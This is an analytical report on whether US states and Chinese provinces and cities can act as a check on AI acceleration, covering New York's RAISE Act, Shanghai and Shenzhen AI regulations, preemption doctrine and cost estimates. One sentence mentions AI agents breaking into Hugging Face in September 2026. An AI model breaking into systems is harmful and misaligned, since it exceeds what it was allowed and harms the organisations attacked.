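# Do US States and Chinese Provinces Slow AI Down or Speed It Up?

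## What US states and Chinese localities can decide about AI

Governments below the national level make laws about AI in both the United States and China. New York State requires the largest AI developers to register by 1 January 2027. From that date, those that have not registered may not build or offer their most powerful models there. Shanghai's 2022 law to promote its AI industry allows city departments to draw up a list of minor offences in AI development that they will not punish.

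The New York duty comes from *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The company must give the state its names, offices, main owners and contact persons, renew the filing at least every two years, and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. It can be charged $1,000 for each day without a filing. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in late 2026 that the state had opened its registration portal, and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it.

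Shanghai's leniency comes from Article 65 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Officials who let a minor offence go unpunished are to criticise the company, advise it or call it in for a talk. The article is stricter about "high-risk" AI products, which it puts on a list and subjects to a compliance review, under procedures that the city government was to write separately.

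In China, one party controls appointments, legislation and courts at every level of government, while in the United States voters choose their state governments, which have powers of their own. Does US federalism preserve a check on the acceleration of AI that China's party-state lacks?

In this report, a *brake* is a government act that delays, conditions or stops the development or release of AI systems. An *accelerator* is a government act that makes development or release faster or cheaper. New York's registration duty is a light brake because it puts a condition on release. Shanghai's list of unpunished offences is an accelerator, but the compliance review in the same article is a brake.

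A *check* is a power to slow AI held by a body that the central government does not appoint and cannot simply overrule. When a ministry in Beijing or an agency in Washington holds up a model, that is a brake but not a check, because the central government is acting itself. A check may still be possible to overrule, but with difficulty. Washington can displace almost any state AI law, but only if Congress passes a statute, which is much harder than sending an order to a subordinate. Much of the argument about American federalism and AI is about how much harder it is.

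### The reach of a US state

A US state doesn't need the federal government's permission to pass a law. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest of the legislative power to the states. New York can therefore impose duties on AI developers under the same general power it uses for restaurants and insurers, and California and Illinois have used that kind of power to pass their own AI safety laws.

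The main limit on states is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law override conflicting state law. Lawyers call this *preemption*, and it is express when Congress writes it into a statute. A 2026 legal note on Mondaq gives two examples of express preemption. Congress barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act sharply restricts state emission rules for new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver.

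Federal law can also preempt state law by implication, even when Congress has not mentioned state law. Judges find implied preemption when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state additions, when a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. For example, a federal statute that ordered developers to keep certain test results secret would preempt a state law that required them to publish those results.

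Preemption has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it, so a president cannot preempt a state law by executive order. President Trump's order of December 2025 led to a Justice Department task force for challenging state AI laws. According to the Mondaq note, a developer's duties change only after the Commerce Department refers a law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a judge grants an injunction.

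Congress is also limited in how it can preempt state law. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A federal statute made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting, but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. In 2014 New Jersey repealed its own ban for casinos and racetracks, leaving part of it in place. The sports leagues sued, and New Jersey won. The Court had held in the 1990s that Congress may not order a state to regulate, or order state officers to enforce federal law, a principle known as anti-commandeering. In *Murphy* it held that Congress also may not forbid a state legislature to pass a law, and called the distinction between the two kinds of order empty.

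The Court added that a federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on a power the Constitution gives Congress and regulates private actors rather than states. The betting statute failed the second requirement because it neither gave private businesses a federal right to take bets nor placed any federal restriction on them.

A federal statute that consisted of the sentence "no state may regulate AI models" would invite the same objection. Congress could fairly easily avoid it by giving developers a federal right to train and release models free of state conditions, or by writing federal duties for developers and making those exclusive. The airline statute is also worded like an order to the states, but it counts as a rule about airlines because its effect is to let them set their own fares and routes. Congress may also let states regulate an activity only if they conform to federal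 standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) pointed out in its note on the case.

*Murphy* protects the states less than it first seems to, because it limits how Congress may override them but still leaves Congress ample room to do so. The states certainly keep control of their own officials, so the federal government cannot force New York's regulators to carry out a federal AI policy. They can also make their own rules where Congress has made none, and they can do so quickly. Six states had legalized sports betting within a year of the ruling, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*.

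Courts can strike down a state law for burdening trade between the states even where Congress has passed no law. Judges infer this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, from the clause that gives Congress power over interstate commerce. They generally strike down laws that favour in-state businesses over outsiders. If a law treats both alike, they apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

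AI developers train a model once and sell it everywhere, so this limit seems well suited to protecting them. Its strength depends on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in stalls too small to turn around in. The state imports most of its pork, so the cost fell largely on farms elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls commerce outside the state in practice.

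All nine justices rejected that argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), but they split on two other questions. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. A different group of six thought judges can do the *Pike* balancing. The law still survived because Justice Barrett, who was among the five, thought no court could weigh the burden against Californians' moral objection to cruelly produced pork.

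The ruling helps the states, and the majority urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down a law that a state has adopted democratically. But it protects AI laws less than it protects pork laws. Barrett reasoned that moral interests and economic costs have no common measure, whereas New York's legislature justified its AI law by the risk of deaths and property damage. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its final text, defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A challenger could argue that a judge is able to weigh quantities like those, though the challenger might still lose once the judge did so.

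The justices also left open what happens when a company cannot comply with two states' laws at once. So far, the states' AI laws differ but do not conflict. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and California gives them 15 days, so reporting within 72 hours satisfies both.

Justice Gorsuch told the pork producers that they could change their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or leave the California market. AI developers have the same choices in principle. The RAISE Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a company could stay out of the state. But complying separately for New York makes little sense for some duties, such as publishing a safety plan, because anyone can read a plan on the developer's website.

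### The reach of a Chinese locality

China is a unitary state, and its provinces and cities make law because the national legislature, the National People's Congress, allows them to. Its *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the terms, which vary with a locality's rank. Shanghai ranks as a province and answers directly to the central government. Shenzhen, the technology centre on the border with Hong Kong, is a city in Guangdong province.

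Article 11 reserves certain subjects for national law, including crimes and punishments, basic taxation, the basic civil and economic systems, and foreign trade. A locality therefore cannot make it a crime to train a dangerous model, and it seems unlikely that one could create a new general rule of civil liability for AI developers. On other subjects, a province-level people's congress may pass "local regulations" suited to local conditions, as long as they do not conflict with the Constitution, national laws or the administrative regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet. It may do so even where no national rule exists yet. Once a national rule takes effect, any local provision that conflicts with it is void, and the locality must revise or repeal it.

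An ordinary large city has much less power to legislate. Article 81 confines its regulations to matters such as urban and rural development, conservation, historic preservation and community-level governance, and an AI industry law does not fit easily among them. The standing committee of the provincial people's congress must also approve each regulation.

Shenzhen can get around this because it has a special economic zone, one of the areas that China opened to foreign investment and market experiments starting in 1980. The National People's Congress has authorized cities with such zones to make regulations for them that adapt national laws and administrative regulations. The adapted provisions prevail over the national ones within the zone. Shenzhen used this power for the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen*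 (2022), whose Chinese title names the zone. Shanghai ranks higher than Shenzhen but has a comparable power only for its Pudong district. Its AI law covers the whole city and is an ordinary local regulation, which gave it less freedom than Shenzhen had.

Shenzhen's greater freedom to legislate as a special economic zone still has limits. In the English text from the Shenzhen Municipal Bureau of Justice, *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Foreign Investment* (2025) opens by tying its provisions to the "foundational principles" of the national foreign investment statute. When a city reports a zone regulation to the central authorities, it must explain each adaptation. The body that gave the authorization can annul a regulation that strays from its purpose, or withdraw the authorization altogether.

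Local governments, as distinct from local people's congresses, can also issue "rules", but these are poorly suited to slowing AI developers down. Under Article 93, a local government rule may not add to the obligations of companies or citizens unless a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation already authorizes it. A mayor who wanted to impose a new duty on AI developers would first have to take it to the people's congress.

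After passing a local regulation, a locality must report it within 30 days to the State Council and to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a smaller body that legislates between the full congress's sessions. The Standing Committee's staff may review the regulation on their own initiative. The State Council and the supreme court can request a review, and companies can recommend one, so an AI developer could do so if it objected to a local duty. If the reviewers find a conflict with higher law, they can send a written opinion to the locality, which then has two months to say whether it will revise or repeal the regulation. The Standing Committee also has the power to annul it.

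On paper, localities have some protection, because the Standing Committee can annul a local regulation for contravening the Constitution, a national law or an administrative regulation, but not merely for being unwise. Local government rules have less protection, since the State Council can change or annul any it finds "inappropriate". But the Standing Committee also has the power to interpret national laws, so it decides both what the higher law means and whether a local regulation violates it. The central government is therefore both a party to the dispute and its judge, whereas a dispute between the US federal government and California goes to judges whom neither side can dismiss.

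China's central government can also change the higher law. A State Council regulation outranks any ordinary local regulation, so China's executive can override a local AI law by issuing a regulation within its functions. An American president who wants to override New York's AI law has to persuade Congress or win in court.

The party probably constrains local governments more than the law does. Article 3 places all legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party. Local people's congresses formally elect governors and mayors, but the party picks the candidates, and the local party secretary outranks the governor or mayor. In province-level units such as Shanghai, the party's central leadership chooses the leaders, with its Organization Department vetting the candidates, and can later promote, transfer or remove them. A Shanghai leader who held back an AI company that Beijing wanted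 to support would therefore be defying the people who decide his next job.

### Four tests for a check

Constitutional rules settle only part of the question. A state may have every right to slow AI down and no wish to, or it may pass a law that developers barely notice. Four tests separate these cases:

1. Does the body have the legal power to slow AI?
2. Is it independent of the central government?
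3. Does it want to use the power?
4. Does its use of the power change what developers do?

A body that fails any one of them provides no working check, however well it does on the others.

Legal power is the easiest to judge because it is written down in legal texts and court rulings. It is also where the two countries differ least. US states have broad power, though Congress can cut it back. Chinese province-level congresses also have legal power, but it is narrower. Shanghai used its power to require compliance review of high-risk AI.

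A local government's independence depends on who picks its officials and who can undo their acts. New York's voters elected Governor Kathy Hochul. In September 2026 she announced the new registration duties and accused the federal government of ignoring AI safety, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA. She called other leaders' refusal to take AI regulation seriously an "abdication of responsibility". President Trump cannot remove her for that, whereas a mayor of Shanghai who spoke of Xi Jinping in the same way would very likely lose the post.

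Whether a government wants to slow AI is harder to judge, because governments rarely want only one thing. Hochul said she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act, which suggests she wants to go further. But the act exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that New York backs. US states and Chinese cities both want the investment and tax revenue that AI companies bring, and independence from the federal government leaves a state as free to speed AI up as to slow it down.

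A law can pass the other three tests and still have no effect on developers. A company that ignored New York's registration duty for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold at which the duty applies. The state could add other sanctions, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But a spokesperson would not tell reporters how the state would act against companies that fail to register. Companies register by filing a form with their addresses, owners and contacts, which need not delay a model.

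## The case that US states keep a check on acceleration

Registering with New York takes little more than a form, but the people who passed the RAISE Act treat the law as a beginning. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the State Assembly, said in the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action in years to come". The case for the states as a check rests partly on what their laws require today, but more on who can pass the next law and how hard it is for the federal government to stop them.

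### The theory of divided power

James Madison wrote *The Federalist 51* in 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. He argued that when people give all their power to one government, only its internal divisions protect them from it. Americans would instead split power twice, first between the national government and the states, and then among the branches of each. He called this a "double security" for the people's rights, because the two governments would control each other as well as themselves.

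Madison thought written limits on power would hold only if officials had the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal reason to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. He was writing about the branches of a single government, but the reasoning also applies to the states. New York's lawmaking power gives Governor Hochul the means to resist Washington, and her job depends on New York voters, some of whom may well reward her for doing so.

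In *States in the Separation of Powers* (2025), Duke law professor Ernest Young explains why the states' power has lasted. The Supreme Court largely stopped enforcing a division between state and national subjects in 1937, when it accepted that Congress had broad power over the economy. Since then, both levels of government have regulated the same businesses, and one of the states' main protections has been the difficulty of passing a federal statute. The deadlock in Congress that defenders of state AI laws often complain about therefore also helps protect those laws.

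The phrase "laboratories of democracy" traces back to Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice, and let officials refuse one where existing sellers already met the demand. Brandeis admitted that nobody knew whether such controls would work, but he thought the country should be free to find out. A single state could "serve as a laboratory", he wrote, and experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Lawmakers face similar uncertainty about AI rules. New York and California already set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and other states can copy whichever works better.

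Jessica Bulman-Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, focuses more on how states restrain a president. Her *Federalism as a Safeguard of the Separation of Powers* (2012) examines programmes in which states administer federal law. When a state and the president disagree about how to run one, the state can claim to be following Congress's wishes more faithfully, and the president then has to defend his reading of the statute. This argument is harder to apply to frontier AI, because Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for the states to administer.

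Her later essay, *Preemption and Commandeering Without Congress* (2018), fits better. In it, she argues that partisan division has sidelined Congress, leaving the states as both the main opponents of a president's policies and the main bodies carrying them out. States Forum's *Firebreak Federalism* similarly argues that politicians now divide by party more than by branch, so when one party controls Washington, the states are more likely than Congress to resist.

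### How one state's law could reach the whole country

Applied to AI, the argument starts with state officials who can act when Washington prefers speed. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, and Bores said its supporters had defeated the president's attempt to stop it. Bores's claim slightly overstates what happened, since the order had no power to stop a governor from signing a bill, but neither he nor Hochul deferred to the president.

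Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that states were still putting pressure on AI companies in June 2026, when a coalition of them subpoenaed OpenAI while the White House and Congress were negotiating a deal to preempt some state AI laws. A subpoena does not by itself slow a model's development, but it makes the company answer to officials whom the White House cannot order to stop.

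A state's AI law matters much more if developers also follow it elsewhere, and California and New York are hard for them to avoid. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI laws* (2025) described California as the state that had gone farthest in regulating AI. A developer that left New York would lose the banks and law firms there as customers. If running two safety processes costs more than running one, a company will tend to apply the stricter one everywhere. Scholars call this the California effect, after the state's rules on car emissions.

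As long as the states' laws are compatible, the strictest one sets the national standard. If Texas required no incident reports, developers would still have to file them in New York. The defenders of the states therefore need only one large state to pass a strict law, because lenient laws elsewhere cannot cancel it. Hochul described the RAISE Act in roughly these terms when she signed it, as part of a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

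This works best for duties that a company cannot confine to one state, such as publishing a safety plan, and less well for a delay. If New York barred the sale of a model for six months, a developer could block New York users and sell to everyone else. California has more leverage because it could put conditions on training and testing inside the state, and a developer would have to move that work to avoid them. Whether a state could delay a frontier model nationwide probably depends on how much moving would cost.

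States also borrow from each other. Hochul said New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework", and Bores said it goes beyond California's in significant ways. Similar proposals have reached Republican states too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill to make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits, and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

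So far, states have copied each other more than they have learned from each other. New York adopted California's framework when it was too new to have produced results. For states to work as the laboratories Brandeis hoped for, someone will have to find out whether incident reports and published plans make models any safer.

Young quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's remark that state governments are "neither regional offices nor administrative agencies of the Federal Government". Shanghai's government is much closer to a regional office, because its leaders, unlike Hochul, owe their posts to the party's central leadership.

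### Support in both parties

State attorneys general have repeatedly opposed attempts to freeze state AI laws. Forty signed a letter in May 2025 against a proposed freeze, which the Senate then rejected by 99 votes to 1. In November, when supporters of a freeze tried to put one in a defence bill, a coalition of 36 wrote another letter, as the law firm Kelley Drye recounts in *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. TechStory, a news site, reported that the attorneys general of New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire led the second letter. The first two are Democrats and the other two Republicans. The coalition warned that preempting the states while Congress did nothing risked "disastrous consequences for our communities", according to Morristown Minute, a local news site.

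Some Republicans whose states did not sign held the same view. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida publicly rejected the freeze, and Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, praised its removal, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority on AI Regulation*. Conservatives also have a reason unrelated to AI for favouring strong states. Ken Ivory, a Republican who leads Utah's Federalism Commission, told a reporter that the alternative is "fighting every four years over red king-blue king", according to an article carried by Missoula Current.

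In June 2026, two members of the House released a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that over two decades state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported. A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, included a three-year bar on certain state duties. Fiefia objected to the length of the bar, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a Washington panel in December 2026.

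But many of these people are not defending a brake on frontier models. The November 2025 letter focused on scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children and the elderly, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, wants Washington to oversee national and international risks and the states to govern how people use AI, as PYMNTS reported in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia would similarly leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, although his own bill contains the same kinds of duties as the state frontier laws.

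One group of state officials has asked outright for a slower pace. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, 26 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders asking for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to "pace AI advancement" (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks to national security and infrastructure*, 2026). They also asked Congress to prohibit federal action that would preempt state laws (Steele, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*, 2026).

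The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (2026), called the coalition bipartisan. Oklahoma's Republican attorney general signed, but Utah and New Hampshire, which had helped lead the letter ten months earlier, did not. It seems easier to unite the parties behind keeping state power than behind using it to slow the leading developers. The signatories also conceded that their tools fell short, saying they were trying to hold the developers to account under existing state laws but that federal oversight was "urgently needed".

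### Nobody elected California

Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana who supported the June draft, said America should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". A related objection is that if California's rule works as a national one, people in Indiana live with its effects without having had a vote on who wrote it.

Brandeis and Madison, whom the defenders cite, lend this argument some support. Brandeis praised state experiments because they put only one state at risk, but an experiment that binds every leading developer in the country puts more than one state at risk. Madison thought a faction could more easily take over a small republic than a large one, and gave Rhode Island as his example. California is large, but a group that could never win a majority in Congress might still win one in the state's legislature.

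Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, concedes much of this. In his letter to Congress on a proposed AI moratorium, he wrote that the best framework would preempt the states in most areas and have state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, but he objected to broad preemption before such a framework exists. On this view, California governs the country only by default. Voters in Indiana elect members of Congress, who can replace California's rule whenever they agree on a federal one.

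Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also wants Congress to act. He told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. He has argued for the past year that only Congress can displace state law, and wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). His position is a decent answer to the democratic objection, because it lets only the legislature elected by the whole country overrule California.

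The reply is most convincing while state laws require little. People in Indiana lose little when a developer publishes a safety plan to satisfy California, but they would have a much stronger complaint if California delayed a useful medical model by a year. The objection therefore gets stronger as the check gets more effective, and defenders would then have to argue that the delay also protects people in Indiana. That is quite plausible for catastrophic risks, since an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen would also affect people outside California.

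### What the case depends on

Separate elections do not guarantee that states will resist federal pressure. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), a summary of an article in the journal *Publius*, says federalism can constrain leaders who concentrate power, depending largely on how a country arranges autonomy, finance and political authority in practice. American states have strong political authority because their voters choose their leaders, but they are more vulnerable to financial pressure. For example, Trump's order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

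States can also weaken their own AI laws without being preempted. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version that, according to EPIC, removed many safety and testing requirements. At the time, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the Justice Department were suing over the original act, and no court had ruled. The case that states check acceleration depends on officials being willing to keep laws under that kind of pressure, and on their wanting to slow frontier development as well as protect consumers.

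This case also depends on Congress not passing a ceiling, meaning a federal law that displaces stricter state rules. The FRONTIER Act would have set a ceiling for rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, one of its two sponsors proposed turning it into a floor, which would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. A ceiling would leave state officials as independent as before, but with little legal power to slow developers down.

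## The case for one national rule

People who want Congress to override state AI laws give two reasons. One is that fifty sets of rules slow American companies down and help China. The other is that the federal government could control the most dangerous models better than any state. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, uses both. He objected to "50 different state requirements for every single product" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, and his bill would also let the government pause a dangerous model.

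The two reasons support different laws. A federal statute that displaced state rules and imposed no requirements on developers would satisfy someone who cares only about speed, but for someone who cares about safety it would be worse than keeping the state rules.

### The argument from speed

When President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, he said the AI race would have one winner, probably the US or China. He added that if companies needed approvals from fifty states, "all you need is one hostile actor" to stop them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). His AI adviser David Sacks complained of "fifty states going in fifty different directions", and Representative Houchin made the same point about China.

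The economic case for one national rule is fairly good. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that states regulate best when markets differ from place to place. But an AI model works as well in Ohio as in Oregon, and it costs a lot to build and little to serve to each extra customer. Local rules therefore bring few local benefits, while each variation adds costs for a company that sells everywhere.

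Those costs fall hardest on small firms, which have fewer sales to cover the same legal work. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the Washington panel in December 2026 that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult, as Keith reported. He also pointed to a conflict in some online safety laws, which require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it.

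However, much of this doesn't apply to the state frontier laws. Their main duties fall only on large developers, so they place little burden on start-ups. They require safety plans and incident reports, but developers don't have to get each model approved. Schruers's example comes from online safety law.

The largest developers also seem less worried than their trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress does.

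The point about China also counts against any rule that slows AI, state or federal. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a federal moratorium on AI development, saying it would lose America its edge over China, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). If delay is the problem, one strict national rule could be worse than fifty weak state rules.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

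CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates what preemption would be worth to the federal budget through 2035. CCIA's chief economist Trevor Wagener, who wrote the paper, attributes $39 billion of the total to cheaper government contracts. He expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and similar firms over ten years. He multiplies a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI by the 20% increase in adoption he assumes preemption would bring, which gives a saving of 3%.

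The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener uses a forecast from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. That would be about $659 billion of extra output in that year. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of output, so the Treasury would collect about $114 billion more. Wagener repeats the calculation for each year from 2026 and adds up the results.

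Arnon compared an economy that has AI with one that doesn't, but Wagener uses the gap between them as the difference between having preemption and not having it. This is valid only if state laws would otherwise wipe out AI's entire contribution to growth for ten years. Elsewhere in the same analysis, he says only that adoption "would likely slow significantly" without preemption.

The revenue estimate shrinks in proportion to the assumed effect of state laws on adoption, which Wagener did not measure. If state laws would halve AI's gain, preemption would bring in about $280 billion. If preemption made the gain 20% larger, matching the rise in adoption that Wagener assumes for contractors, it would bring in about $112 billion. If state laws hardly affect adoption, preemption would bring in almost nothing.

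Arnon's own numbers are another reason for doubt. In an analysis he calls very preliminary, he estimates that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA attributes a larger gain to preemption alone, though the comparison isn't exact because deficits depend on spending as well as revenue. Arnon also based his adoption timeline on technologies such as the commercial web and cloud computing. Those spread while states could pass their own laws, so his forecast may already include some slowing from state law.

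CCIA's estimate has also changed a lot. Six months earlier, its *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, using the same two channels but different inputs. Preemption could still save money, but $600 billion is closer to an estimate of what AI is worth to the Treasury than of what state laws cost it.

### How many of the bills concern frontier models

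States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the same CCIA analysis. Sacks cited a similar number, 1,200, for bills introduced in 2026. Very few of the 2025 bills related to frontier development.

In *The State of State AI*, a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) counted 210 bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, after leaving out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law and several other groups. They classed 2.9% of the 210, or about six bills, as bills on frontier or foundation models, and another 5.4% as bills on AI safety.

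The enacted laws are even further from frontier development. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 136 laws, including some that only set up study groups or allow tests of self-driving cars. It found that 110 placed no mandate on private developers or deployers, and that 65 dealt with deepfakes. California's SB 53 was the only frontier safety law on the list, because New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. CCIA's data stop at 10 July 2025, before SB 53 became law, so its 131 enacted laws probably include no frontier safety law.

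The result is much the same over a longer period. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for AI developers or deployers. Hayden is open to a federal standard, but he thinks the state laws broadly agree with one another. In 2026, companion chatbots were the most active area of state legislation, with more than 100 bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

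Counting laws can also understate the problem, because one law in the right state may bind the whole industry. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite Vermont, which passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. No other state had such a law in force. Less than a month after Vermont's took effect, President Obama signed a statute that replaced it with a much weaker national rule. Food companies had feared that other states would copy Vermont. Experts broadly agreed that the foods posed no extra risk, and many people believed prominent labels would confuse shoppers.

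Fu and Phillips-Robins looked for a similar case in AI in September 2025 and did not find one. State laws had not come into conflict as feared, and the bills aimed at frontier developers mostly proposed transparency requirements. Three of those bills have since become law, which strengthens the case for national rules. But New York built its law on California's, which could be the start of either a common standard or a patchwork.

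### What compliance costs

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, say that California's rules on automated decisions, combined with its new privacy and cybersecurity requirements, will cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. They also report a survey in which 65% of small businesses worried about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would use AI less if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's.

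The Chamber also used an economic model to estimate the effect of applying Colorado's 2024 AI Act to the whole country. It found that small businesses' investment in AI could slow by 0.17% and that 92,000 jobs could be lost. If the law also lowered productivity by 1%, as a separate study had projected for Colorado, the national loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of output by 2030.

These figures measure the cost of strict rules, not the cost of differences between states' rules. The Chamber's simulation gives every state the same law, so a federal statute with Colorado's requirements would presumably cost just as much. The $16,000 is likewise the cost of one state's rules, and most of it would remain if Congress copied them. To find the cost of variation, a researcher would have to compare firms that face several different rules with firms that face one equally strict rule.

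Another weakness of the survey is that it records what owners expect to do rather than what they did. Colorado has also since replaced the act the simulation was based on with a weaker one.

Car emissions rules give a rough idea of how much variation an industry can bear. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers at first argued that California was a special case and that nobody else needed to follow. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state standards but let California seek a waiver, and the industry adapted to two standards. Frontier developers now must follow three state laws that impose largely similar duties. That is probably tolerable, but a dozen laws with different definitions and audit rules might not be.

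### The argument from safety

An AI catastrophe could harm the whole country, but one state may bear the cost of preventing it. If California wrote strict rules and developers left, Californians would lose the jobs and tax revenue. California's legislature answers only to Californians, so it has a reason to regulate less than the whole country would want. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the standard economic principle that the most local government able to manage a problem should handle it, as long as that government bears the full effects of its policies. No state bears the full effects of its policies on catastrophic AI risk.

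States also lack the means to judge the danger. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon is hard without classified information, which federal agencies hold and state regulators generally don't. Technical staff are also scarce, and fifty state agencies would compete for them. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the Food and Drug Administration, which employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as cases where Congress gathered expertise in one place. For AI, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

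A federal law could also place stricter limits on developers. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum safety requirements, license independent auditors to check compliance, and let the government pause a model that poses a "present or impending catastrophic risk". In November 2026, Trahan proposed adding a power to order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. A developer could not avoid a federal order by blocking users in one state.

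Even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Fu and Phillips-Robins also think the case for federal rules is strongest for model development. Safety is therefore a stronger argument against the state frontier laws than speed, since the speed argument relies on counts of laws about other subjects.

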